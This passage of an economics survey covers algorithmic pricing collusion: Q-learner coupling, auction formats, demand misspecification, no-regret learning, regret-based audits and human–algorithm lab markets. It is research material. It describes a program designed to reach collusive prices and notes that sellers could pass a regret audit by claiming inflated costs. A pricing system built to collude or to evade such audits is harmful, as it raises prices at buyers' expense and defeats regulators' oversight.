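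Both programs now earn 3.60. Occasionally one of them tries defecting and earns 3.80. After enough of these trials, its estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it begins to defect regularly. The other program, still cooperating, earns only 1.80, so its estimate for cooperating drops until it falls below its estimate for defecting, and it defects too. It then rarely cooperates, so its estimate for cooperating stops falling. Both programs are back to earning 2, and the cycle begins again.

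A program that cooperated often enough against a defector would learn that defecting earns more. These programs seldom cooperate against a defector because they switch actions at almost the same time, so each program's estimate of what an action earns mostly reflects rounds in which both took it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling. It doesn't depend on threats, since neither program remembers the last round. Even so, an outsider would see long periods of cooperation broken by brief price wars, much as in Green and Porter's theory.

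For identical starting estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling is possible only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8 the threshold is two-thirds, far more exploration than researchers normally use. At g = 1.1 it is just under 10 per cent. Above the threshold the programs always end up defecting. Below it, some starting estimates still lead to defection and others to the cooperative pattern, in which the programs prefer cooperation at least half the time. The same equations give a threshold of about 39 per cent for the two-price market. The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so even sellers who ignore the future entirely can become coupled.

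Abada and colleagues found that memoryless learners that keep exploring at a constant rate do not end up cooperating. The two results are compatible if "end up" means settling permanently, because coupled programs keep returning to cooperation but never settle on it.

### Learning about every action at the same speed

Coupling depends on how fast a program learns about one action relative to another. A Q-learner updates only the action it has just taken, so with 10 per cent exploration its preferred action gets nineteen updates for every one to the other action. More exploration narrows this gap, so enough exploration ends the coupling.

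Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if a program learns about all its actions equally fast on average, and one action is best whatever its opponents do, the program will learn to take that action. This holds for any number of opponents, even if they use different software. One way to equalise the speeds is to update the estimate for every action after each round, as some of Asker and colleagues' programs did. Another is to make larger updates for rarely taken actions, so that an action taken in 5 per cent of rounds gets updates nineteen times as large as one taken in 95 per cent. The second method works without knowledge of demand, but a few unusual rounds can distort the estimate for a rarely taken action.

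The theorem helps explain why prices in Asker and colleagues' market fell close to cost when the programs did this. No single price is always best in that market, but Banchio and Mantegazza extend the proof by ruling out inferior prices step by step until only the two lowest above cost remain. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also proves convergence to competitive prices, for a class of "mean-based" algorithms that observe only the profit from the price they chose. So limited information alone does not lead to high prices; the outcome also depends on how the program uses that information.

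Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling should count as collusion because it systematically supports high profits. It would not count under Harrington's definition, because no seller uses a reward-punishment scheme.

### First-price and second-price auctions

When all the bidders in an auction bid low, they gain at the auctioneer's expense, so low bids are equivalent to high prices in a market. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two memoryless Q-learners that bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's. The competitive benchmark is a bid of 0.95 in both.

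After up to a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price format and 0.24 in the first-price format. The theory of repeated games would not predict this gap, because grim trigger can sustain the lowest bid at similar discount factors in both formats, above 0.49 in the first-price auction and above 0.51 in the second-price auction. These programs also lacked the memory needed to play grim trigger.

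The difference comes from what the winner learns about lower bids. Suppose one program bids 0.30 and the other 0.95. In a first-price auction, the high bidder could earn more by bidding 0.35, so its bids drift down towards its rival's. The two are then likely to meet again at a low level. In a second-price auction, the high bidder pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid. To test this explanation, Banchio and Skrzypacz made the programs try lower bids that looked almost as good as the current one. Bids then tended to settle below the competitive level in both formats.

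They also tested whether second-price auctions were competitive simply because each bidder has one bid that is best whatever the rival does. No such bid exists when the winner pays a mixture of the two bids, but the programs still bid competitively when the mixture was close to the second price.

Telling each bidder the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auction competitive as well, and bids in the simulations rose to about 0.90. Suppose both programs bid 0.30, each winning half the time and earning 0.35 on average. One switches to 0.35 and wins every time, the other follows, and they now earn 0.325 each. Without the extra information, both still have a higher estimate for 0.30 than for 0.35 and eventually return to it. With the information, each can calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing against a rival bidding 0.35, so its estimate for 0.30 drops sharply.

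Google began giving buyers this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that sharing the information could backfire if bidders switched to programs with memory, which might use it to monitor each other.

Second-price auctions do not always prevent collusion either. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers whose programs chose which of three search keywords to bid on, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. Bidding on all three was best whatever the rival did. But in 18 of 50 runs, each program learned not to bid on its rival's brand, which doubled both advertisers' expected profit from 0.30 to 0.60 a round. The programs always bid their true value on the keywords they chose, so the second-price rule could not stop them from dividing up the keywords.

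### From "always low" to win-stay lose-shift

None of these programs remembers past rounds, so they cannot learn to punish. Bertrand and colleagues prove, without using the smooth approximation, that two Q-learners with a one-round memory and a shared table can move from "always low" to win-stay lose-shift.

In the two-price market at δ = 0.95, the starting entry for charging high after both firms charged low must lie between 4.46 and 5.57. The starting entry for charging high after both charged high must lie between 5.57 and 6.75, and must also exceed the one for charging low after both charged low. Here 4.46 is the value of earning the low-price profit in every period, and 6.75 is the value of earning the high-price profit in every period. The middle limit, 5.57, is the value when both firms alternate together between low and high prices, starting with low.

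Without exploration, learning then goes through three phases:

1. Both sellers charge low until the low-price entry for that situation falls below the high-price entry. They then respond to a round of low prices by charging high.
2. They still respond to a round of high prices by charging low, so they alternate between the two. Bertrand and colleagues call this rule lose-shift. The entry for charging low after high prices falls towards 5.57, until charging high looks better there too.
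3. Both sellers now charge high after any round in which their prices matched. The entry for doing so rises towards 6.75, and they never change course again.

The finished strategy charges the low price after a round in which the prices differed, which makes undercutting unprofitable for patient sellers. The final strategies form a genuine collusive equilibrium, but the sellers never learned this punishment, because sellers that share a table and never explore always charge the same price as each other. The punishment is left over from the original "always low" strategy, which gives some support to Lambin's view that apparent punishments can be remnants of early estimates.

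Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to sellers that explore. If exploration and the learning rate are small enough, the sellers reach either win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Lose-shift is not an equilibrium, however, and earns only about 0.28 a round in the two-price market, which weakens the guarantee. In simulations, cooperation was common at low exploration rates and disappeared at a rate of 20 per cent. Neural-network learners that first trained against a random opponent also went from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift.

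The proof's main limitation is that it assumes the sellers share one table. Sellers who share a table always learn to return to the high price together, whereas the sellers in Den Boer and colleagues' paper had to learn this separately but at about the same time. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which sellers with separate tables still play win-stay lose-shift most of the time, but leave a proof for that case to future work.

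### What the programs keep track of

What sellers remember may also affect how they learn. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) studies actor-critic programs, the same family as Frick's sellers. The proof assumes that the programs' value estimates become nearly accurate, that the programs adjust their pricing or output rules in ever smaller steps, and that they never stop experimenting. Accurate estimates are hard to get when the rival is also learning. Under these assumptions, the programs have a positive chance of settling on an equilibrium if it attracts nearby rules, and no chance if it repels them.

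In Possnig's main example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price is either high or low, with a low price more likely the more they produce. When its rival produces one more unit, a firm's best output for the current round changes by b, which lies between −1 and 0 in this market. The rival's extra unit also affects which situation the firms will face next, which changes the firm's best output by a further amount, d. Competition is unstable when b + d lies outside the range from −1 to 1, because each firm then responds to a small error by its rival with a larger change of its own.

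If the programs observe only the last price, the effects that make up d cancel out. Competition is then stable if it would be stable for firms that ignored the future. That does not rule out collusion, because more than one outcome can be stable.

The effects add up instead if the programs track a signal with two values, A and B, that switches whenever the price is low and stays the same whenever it is high. Possnig proves that, for some demand and cost functions, competition is then unstable and a collusive equilibrium exists. In that equilibrium, the firms produce little in A and a lot in B. A firm that produces too much in A makes a low price more likely, which would move both firms to B, where profits are low. If a firm produces too little in B, a high price becomes more likely, and both firms would then stay in B. In a numerical example, programs that started close to competition moved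 towards the collusive equilibrium.

The signal in effect records whether the number of low prices so far is odd or even, and both programs must use the same signal. Few firms would choose to track this, but Possnig argues that many other signals could destabilise competition, because only the total strength of their effect matters. If so, a regulator would need to know what data a program uses as well as how it learns.

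### A program designed to collude

*Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* (Meylahn and den Boer, 2022) presents an algorithm designed to look for collusion, with a guarantee. The algorithm makes small trial changes to a price and moves it in whichever direction raises revenue. Neither firm needs to know the demand curve beforehand.

If both firms use the algorithm, prices converge to the level that maximises their joint revenue, provided that both firms do better there than under competition. When the firms differ, one of them may do worse, and prices then converge to a competitive equilibrium. This part of the proof assumes that each firm uses a mistaken demand model, in which it has no competitor. If only one firm uses the algorithm and its rival's strategy belongs to a certain class, the algorithm's price converges to the best reply to the price on which the rival settles.

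A firm could therefore install the program without knowing whether its rival would cooperate. Meylahn and den Boer see the program as evidence that algorithmic collusion is a real threat, and note that collusion is easier when firms share demand information, even implicitly, and use the same algorithm.

### Firms that can decode each other's algorithms

In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) reaches the strongest conclusion, that pricing algorithms inevitably lead to collusion within certain parameter ranges. The learners in his model are the firms, not the programs. Each firm commits to an algorithm for a while, its rival can find out what the algorithm does, and each can occasionally revise its own.

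Lamba and Zhuk (2026) prove a version for two prices in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*. An algorithm in their model is a rule that sets a firm's price according to its rival's. Suppose the rival's algorithm always charges the low price. A firm loses nothing by choosing an algorithm that matches the rival's price, since it will charge the low price either way. When the rival next revises its algorithm, it sees that the firm will match a high price, and in the two-price market it can earn 0.3375 a round instead of 0.2229. It chooses a matching algorithm too, because the firm would gain by undercutting one that always charged the high price. Both firms end up at the high price, as they do from any other starting point.

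The proof requires firms to revise their algorithms so rarely that they choose the best reply to the rival's current algorithm and give little weight to what the rival will do after its next revision. Lamba and Zhuk measure that weight by β, and their condition holds in the two-price market when β is below about 0.10. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, this means revising the algorithm less than once in about 175 years. The condition is stricter than necessary. In a numerical example, collusion was still the only equilibrium at β = 0.4, or one revision in 30 years. Five revisions a year would put β at about 0.99, where a wide range of outcomes is possible, as the folk theorem suggests.

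Lamba and Zhuk narrow these outcomes by requiring each firm's choice to depend only on its rival's current algorithm. Both firms then earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. Lamba and Zhuk defend the restriction by arguing that the equilibria it excludes involve long, irregular sequences of algorithms that no firm would plausibly expect.

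The assumption that firms can decode each other's software is reasonable for such simple rules, because a firm can charge each possible price once and observe the response. The assumption is much less reasonable for a program that is still learning, because its response to the same price may change by next week. Banchio and Mantegazza object that such models leave out learning, the defining feature of the programs that worry regulators.

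### From two prices to fifteen

Coupling explains why memoryless programs can keep earning more than they would under competition, and why this extra profit disappears when they update every price. The 39 per cent threshold suggests that memoryless sellers with two prices could become coupled at ordinary exploration rates. But this does not settle the disagreement between Lambin and Calvano's team, because the theorem does not cover the fifteen prices and exploration that fades to zero that both teams used.

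For sellers with a memory, the proof by Bertrand and colleagues shows that Q-learning can lead to win-stay lose-shift, the most common outcome in den Boer and colleagues' simulations. The proof doesn't explain how the simulated sellers got there, because they started with an entry of about 4.6 for the high price in every row, below the 5.57 that the proof requires after a round of high prices. With those starting values, two sellers that shared a table and never explored would keep alternating between high and low prices. Random exploration must have led the simulated sellers to win-stay lose-shift, but no theorem here describes how.

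The route in the proof is also fast, and could take only a few hundred rounds with a learning rate of 0.15. The sellers in the 2020 experiment took far longer, and their punishments faded over several rounds instead of ending after one. The proofs do not show that such programs must learn these punishments, nor do they show how often they will or why profits fall as more sellers join the market.

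## High prices without threats

A program can punish price cuts only if it remembers past prices, and Q-learners become coupled only if they learn faster about some prices than about others. Sellers can reach high prices even when neither condition holds, for example when firms leave their rivals out of an ordinary demand estimate, or when one seller learns well and the other never reacts.

### Leaving rivals out of the demand curve

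Many firms use much simpler software than Q-learning. This software fits a straight line to the firm's own past prices and sales, charges the price that would earn the most on that line, then adds the result to its data and fits the line again. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulate two firms with no production costs. Each firm's sales equal 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price. Under competition, both firms charge 1.56 and earn 2.44 a round. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 2.08, which earns each of them 2.60.

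If a firm raises its price by 0.10 and its rival does nothing, the firm sells 0.10 fewer units. If the rival raises its price by the same amount at the same time, the firm sells only 0.06 fewer, because some of the rival's customers switch to it. A program that does not record the rival's price attributes the 0.06 drop entirely to its own price increase. It therefore underestimates how sensitive buyers are to price, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

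The mistake can last forever. Suppose both firms charged 1.50 in one round and each sold 1.6 units, then both charged 2.50 in another and each sold 1.0. Both results fit the line "2.5 minus 0.6 times my price", on which the best price is 2.08. Both firms charge that price and sell 1.25 units each, as the line predicts, so neither program changes its estimate. Either firm could increase its earnings to 2.78 by cutting only its own price to 1.67, but neither program has data from rounds in which only one price changed.

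William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt analysed firms of this kind in 2015 and found that prices could settle below, at or above the competitive level, depending on how the firms started. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) point out in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that Cooper and his coauthors built a special three-round history for each price at which they wanted the market to freeze. That shows which prices can last, but not which ones firms are likely to reach.

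Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai showed in 2021 that programs can make the same mistake without fitting a demand curve. Their sellers used a method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", which averages the past profit from each price, adds a bonus for prices it has seldom tried, and charges the price with the highest total. Suppose two such programs enter the two-price market, and one tries the low price first while the other tries the high one. In the next round they swap. Both have now recorded a profit of 0.3679 for the low price and 0.1180 for the high one, and because UCB involves no randomness, they make identical choices from the third round on. The low price now earns each of them 0.2229, so its average falls. When the bonus leads them to retry the high price, they do so together and each earns 0.3375. They never undercut each other again, so they don't learn that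 undercutting is profitable.

This lockstep requires identical programs and, in the simplest version, demand without random shocks, because chance differences in sales would give the two programs different records.

### When price experiments move together

Firms that keep experimenting can correct their estimates, provided their experiments are unrelated. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers who try small changes around their current price, estimate demand from that batch of trials and move part of the way towards the price that looks best. In the linear market above, let λ be the average rise in the rival's trial price when the firm's own trial price is 1 higher. If neither firm sees the other's price, both end up charging

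2.5/(1.6 − 0.4λ).

When the sellers' price experiments are unrelated (λ = 0), they reach the competitive price of 1.56. At λ = 0.5 the price is 1.79, and at λ = 1 it is the joint monopoly price. These are the same prices as in a conjectural variations equilibrium, which economists have long studied and in which each firm expects its rivals to partly match its price changes. The sellers here reach them without any expectations about their rivals.

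Light and Wang's proof assumes that each firm's sales respond strongly enough to its own price compared with its rivals' prices, and that demand does not curve too sharply. With logit demand, these conditions typically hold when no seller's market share is too large.

Separate firms may experiment with prices at the same time for ordinary reasons. Amazon limits how often outside software can send it requests, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches. Repricing tools often reset prices at night, and holiday sales change many prices at once. But correlated experiments do not always raise prices. Light and Wang show that if small sellers track one major seller and miss the others, the bias can reverse and push prices below the competitive level. A seller that observes every rival's price does not have this bias.

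Baek and colleagues prove that prices can rise even when firms' price experiments are unrelated. The firms in their model set prices independently at random for a period, then stop experimenting and fit a line to their whole history after every round. In a market with linear demand and identical firms, prices end up above the competitive level if the firms' average starting prices are similar and either all above or all below that level. With two firms, more than a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages meet these conditions.

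When the firms start from the same average price, vary it only a little and then price for a very long time, the theory predicts the exact outcome. In the linear market, two firms that start around 1.20 first estimate demand correctly and move towards the competitive price of 1.49. Because both are raising their prices, buyers appear less and less price-sensitive in the new data, and the firms continue past 1.49 to 2.08. Firms that start above 2.08 come down to it together. Firms that start between these two benchmarks, say at 1.80, stay there. Their first estimates imply that a lower price would be more profitable, but even a tiny joint cut flattens the fitted demand line enough to make 1.80 appear optimal.

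The theorem assumes identical firms and infinitely many rounds, so Baek and colleagues also simulated apartment pricing in Greater Boston. They used other researchers' demand estimates and treated observed rents as the competitive benchmark. Simulated rents quickly rose above that benchmark for a wide range of starting conditions.

The two papers differ in what the firms do with old data. Light and Wang's sellers estimate demand from only the latest batch of trials, so a gradual joint rise in prices from one batch to the next does not distort their estimates. Baek's firms keep all their data, and the data from the joint rise soon outweighs the data from their early experiments.

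Wu and Zeevi study firms that keep all their data and continue to experiment with prices. If the firms reduce their experimentation over time at the rate that suits a monopolist, prices can settle almost anywhere. Three runs of the linear market with identical settings ended near the competitive price, near the joint monopoly price and in between. Prices converge to the competitive level if the firms never reduce their experimentation, though the constant variation reduces their revenue. Firms have a reason to experiment that much because the seller whose price varies most gets the most accurate estimates.

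A seller can also record its rivals' prices and include them in its estimates. Wu and Zeevi find that such a seller earns more in the long run than one that ignores those prices, whatever its rivals do, so they conclude that ignoring rivals is not a reliable way to collude. Their result assumes that the seller can see the relevant prices, but a shop on Amazon may also compete with other websites and local stores, whose prices are harder to collect.

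### Two kinds of regret

All these firms rely on an incomplete model of demand. Computer scientists have designed other programs that need no model and come with a guarantee about regret. Regret is how much more a seller would have earned by changing its past choices in a specified way, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same.

Suppose one buyer arrives each round, will pay up to 1, and buys from the cheaper of two sellers. Production costs nothing, and prices are multiples of 0.10. If both sellers charge the same price, each gets the sale half the time. The table follows one seller for four rounds.

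| Round | Rival's price | Seller's price | Seller's profit | Profit from always charging 0.90 | Profit from replacing 1.00 with 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.60 |

External regret compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price. Here that price is 0.90, which would have earned 1.80, the same as the seller earned, so external regret is zero. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each price the seller used. Keeping 0.40 and replacing 1.00 with 0.90 would have earned 2.60, so swap regret is 0.80, or 0.20 a round. Only swap regret detects that the seller shared the market at the monopoly price in half the rounds.

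A no-regret program's average regret per round is guaranteed to shrink towards zero, whatever its rivals do. One standard method, exponential weights, picks prices at random, giving higher probability to those that would have earned more so far. By a bound in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), with ten prices and profits of at most 1, its expected external regret is at most about 0.03 a round after 10,000 rounds. The program must know what every price would have earned, although other versions need less information. To drive average swap regret towards zero as well, a program can run a separate copy of the method for each price and have each copy learn mainly from rounds in which the program is likely to charge that price.

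### What happens when every seller has the guarantee

Two kinds of equilibrium can be described using a hypothetical mediator who picks a past round at random and privately tells each seller the price it charged then. The record of play is a correlated equilibrium of the stage game if no seller could gain by charging a different price after hearing its own. A coarse correlated equilibrium meets a weaker condition, that no seller could gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to a single price beforehand. The record approaches the set of correlated equilibria when all sellers have vanishing swap regret, and the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria when they have only vanishing external regret. In both cases, prices may keep cycling rather than settle.

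Correlated equilibria usually have competitive prices, because they are defined for a game with a single round, where nobody can punish a price cut later. In the one-buyer market, a seller told to charge the highest price the mediator ever recommends will at best share the buyer, and would do better by charging less, so that price cannot be part of a correlated equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out the next price down, and so on until only the lowest prices remain.

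Some coarse correlated equilibria contain high prices, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two sellers in this market end up at competitive prices if both use exponential weights or a similar method. The weaker guarantee offers less protection against a rival that uses a different method. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller manipulates a program with this guarantee into charging high prices in a constant share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has external regret in the long run.

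### A learner and a seller that never reacts

Avoiding swap regret does not guarantee low prices if only one seller does it. Suppose that, in the one-buyer market with very fine price steps, one seller uses a no-regret program. The other draws its price from the same lottery every round, regardless of what the first seller does. The lottery's lowest price is k. For any price p from k up to just below 1, the chance of drawing a price above p is k/p, and the seller draws exactly 1 with probability k.

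The learner gets the buyer whenever its price is lower, which happens with probability k/p when it charges p, so every price in the range earns it p × k/p = k on average. The other seller can break the tie by charging 1 slightly more often, which makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then charges that price almost all the time.

It gets the buyer only when the lottery produces a price of 1, and so earns about k. In all other rounds the lottery price is lower and the fixed seller makes the sale. Its average profit is

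∫ p × (k/p²) dp from k to 1 = k × ln(1/k).

This is highest at k = 1/e (about 0.37), where its value is also about 0.37. Each seller earns about 0.37 a round, compared with almost nothing under competition, and the buyer pays 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best lottery for grids of up to 200 prices and found the same profits, apart from a small correction for the size of the price steps.

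The fixed seller doesn't need to find the best lottery. If it picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the learner's best price is 0.50. The learner earns 0.25, the random seller 0.125, and the buyer pays 0.375 on average. The paper's general theorem covers any program without external regret, paired with any strategy that earns at least as much as random pricing. It shows that both sellers earn at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit, however fine the price grid, though the fraction in the proof is tiny.

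A similar result holds when demand shifts smoothly between the sellers, as long as buyers are sensitive enough to price. In both models the buyer always buys from one of the sellers, so high prices never reduce total sales. The effect requires more than two prices. In the two-price market, the low price earns more whatever the rival charges, so no lottery could lead a no-regret program to charge the high one.

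If the learner has no swap regret, the two programs are approximately a Nash equilibrium in the choice of software, because neither seller can earn appreciably more by changing its program. The learner already charges the best price against the lottery. The fixed seller could undercut the learner's price of 0.99 by charging 0.98 in every round, but the learner would soon go below 0.98 and the price would fall. No strategy, even one that changes over time, can earn appreciably more against the learner than the best lottery does.

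### Is this collusion?

This pair fits neither of Calvano and colleagues' two categories. It isn't genuine collusion, because the sellers don't punish price cuts, and it isn't spurious collusion, because neither seller is missing a chance to earn more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without explicit threats.

Undercutting by the learner differs from the punishment a grim-trigger seller threatens, even though the fixed seller keeps its prices high to avoid it. A grim-trigger seller gives up profit in the current round to punish its rival, or at least promises to keep prices low after it has a reason to raise them. The learner lowers its price only when doing so would have earned more against the prices it has seen. Any competitive shop does the same, so a regulator could not prohibit it without prohibiting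 ordinary competition.

Harrington's definition can accommodate this example by classifying it as something other than collusion. The example is a bigger problem for the argument that high prices without punishment will not last, because neither firm can find better software and the buyer keeps paying 0.74.

Hartline disagrees that the example is collusion. "Collusion is a two-way thing," he says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, and a seller must be able to avoid it by its own actions. The learner has done everything it could, but the fixed seller could have earned 0.98 instead of 0.37 by always charging 0.98, because the learner charged about 0.99 round after round. Hartline would ban the fixed seller's program for having so much regret. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, replies that a seller can have regret just by being "kind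 of dumb", which has not been illegal.

### Auditing sellers by their regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators require every pricing program to show low swap regret. A seller could comply whatever its rivals did, without revealing its code, and could still respond to private information. For example, a hotel that knows demand is higher during the week may charge more then, as long as each of its prices is close to the best one for the days when it is charged.

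External regret would be too lenient a standard. In one of the paper's examples, a seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price charged to every buyer would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it has swap regret.

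For each round, the seller records the probability of its program charging each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold. To estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge, the auditor divides the sales at the price drawn by that price's probability and enters zero for all other prices. Suppose a program has a 0.05 probability of charging 0.90. If it draws that price and sells one unit, the auditor counts 20 units at 0.90 for that round. The auditor counts none in the 95 per cent of rounds when the program draws another price, so the estimate is right on average. The auditor then looks for the price replacements that would have raised profit the most, adds a margin of error to the estimated gain and fails the seller if the total exceeds a set limit.

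These estimates are very noisy when the program seldom tries some prices. Hartline and colleagues calculate how many rounds are enough for a given margin of error:

2 × ln(2m²/f) × (mP/w)² × (1/x + 1)².

Here m is the number of prices, P the highest price, w the margin of error, x the lowest probability with which the program charges any price, and f the accepted chance of a wrong result. In the two-price market, a seller at the high price has a regret of 0.0304 a round when its rival charges the same. The formula gives about 300 million rounds if the margin is half that regret, the accepted chance of error is 5 per cent and the program charges each price at least 5 per cent of the time. A seller who reprices every minute would take more than 500 years to play that many. If the program charges each price at least 1 per cent of the time, the formula gives nearly 7 billion rounds. The formula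 covers the worst case, so a real audit might need far fewer rounds, but a small shop could not supply anywhere near this many.

Sellers would also have to charge some prices only to satisfy the auditor. Hartline and colleagues dropped this requirement in their 2025 version. If a seller never charges a certain price, perhaps because it prefers 2.99 to 3.00, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. The seller passes if even that regret is low. When a program learns slowly, the auditor can also estimate the program's probability of charging each price from how often it charged that price over a period.

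### What the audit would catch and miss

Unlike a test for punishment, the audit could detect two memoryless sellers stuck at the high price. It could also detect two firms that ignore each other's prices and settle at 2.08 in the linear market, where each firm's regret is 0.17 a round.

Two grim-trigger sellers have the same regret as the memoryless pair, because regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed and so leaves out the punishment that a price cut would trigger. Hartline and colleagues propose a statistical test based on regret, which a seller can pass only by pricing as if its rivals would never respond. Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to price this way. Hartline and colleagues argue that the test is fair because well-known programs can pass it, but firms whose only fault is pricing badly would also fail.

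Sellers could pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs. The auditor usually knows only a range of possible costs, and uses the one that gives the seller the lowest regret. In the two-price market, the true cost is 1 per unit and the monopoly price is 1.9250. By the demand formula, two firms with a cost of about 1.53 would charge that same price under ordinary competition. An auditor who considered 1.53 possible would therefore pass two firms charging the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with Q-learners. Estimated regret was high when the auditor used a narrow, accurate range of costs, and low when the range extended far above the true cost. They recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market. This would make the audit slower and more open to dispute.

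The audit may also conflict with laws that try to stop pricing programs from exchanging information. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that for any program without swap regret, and any opponent from a broad class of gradual learners, there are games in which at least one player picks up useful information from the other's behaviour. That player's choices come to track the other's, so it does better than it could have done with any single fixed action. The paper concludes that rules against all implicit communication, which it finds in recent California and New York laws, would rule out programs that compete properly. However, the proof uses specially constructed games and does not show that the problem arises in ordinary pricing markets.

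## Laboratory markets with people and algorithms

Programs that charge more than the competitive benchmark might still charge less than human managers would, because people also collude without talking to each other. The harm to buyers therefore depends on what managers would have charged without the software. Economists estimate this by paying people to run imaginary firms in markets where the experimenter sets costs and demand.

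### How well people collude without talking

Tacit collusion in these experiments depends heavily on the number of sellers. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) reviewed earlier experiments in which firms chose quantities, and ran new ones with two to five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the one-round equilibrium quantity, and groups of four or five never colluded.

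Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), however, later pooled the existing experiments and added two of their own in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*. They found that collusion declines from two sellers to three, and again from three to four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites a study in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant when the participants were managers.

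People in some of these markets compete fiercely over the first 25 to 50 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth extended play to 1,200 rounds and confirmed an earlier finding that pairs slowly become collusive, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared markets with and without communication between firms and found that communication raised profits for any number of firms. The increase was largest in markets with a medium number of firms, perhaps because two firms can often keep prices high without talking.

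### People and Q-learners in the same market

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) put people and Q-learning programs in the same market. Two or three sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make. Sixty simulated buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 4. Sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The seller with the lowest price gets all the buyers, and tied sellers share them. Werner uses a price of 1 as the competitive benchmark, and the monopoly price is 4.

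Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 points each. If one undercuts to 3, it earns 180, and if both then charge 1, they earn 30 each. With three sellers, the corresponding figures are 80, 180 and 20. Each round has a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another, so δ is 0.95. This is well above the level at which grim trigger would sustain the monopoly price, which is 0.40 with two sellers and about 0.63 with three, so collusion is possible in both markets.

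The 313 participants came from the University of Düsseldorf's pool of volunteers. They played three repeated games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new people in each game, and saw all the prices after every round. In mixed markets they knew which firms used a program, but not how it worked. A participant who made no decisions received the program's profits, so the others had reason to think that undercutting it would reduce someone's earnings.

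The programs had already learned by playing against each other in a simulation of the market. Werner ran 10 million simulations for each market size and then selected a program as a firm might, looking for one that earned well in all situations and seldom chose a reply when a better one was available. The selected program stopped learning before it played against people.

| Sellers | Average market price | Profit gain Δ |
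|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 | 49% |
| One person, one program | 2.61 | 54% |
| Two programs | 3.97 | 99% |
| Three people | 1.86 | 29% |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 | 11% |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 | 49% |
| Three programs | 2.26 | 42% |

Joint profit is 60 times the market price, so the profit gains follow from the prices. Every buyer still buys at a price of 4, so any gain to the sellers is an equal loss to the buyers. Together, the buyers keep about 2 points of surplus a round when both sellers are programs and about 91 when both are people. Under competition they would keep 180.

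Replacing one of two human sellers with a program made no significant difference to the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. With three sellers, replacing one person seems to have lowered the price, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). Replacing a second person raised it again, to about the level that three programs reached.

People also charged more with practice. The average price between two people rose from 2.14 in the first game to 2.75 in the second and 2.84 in the third, still well below the programs' 3.97. Among three people it rose from 1.57 to 1.95 and then 2.40. Three programs charged significantly more than three people in the first two games, but by the third game the difference had disappeared. Both patterns held when Werner ran further sessions with six games instead of three.

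### Why one program can lower the price

The selected program plays a version of win-stay lose-shift. It charges 4 after a round in which everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1, and it charges 1 in nearly all other cases.

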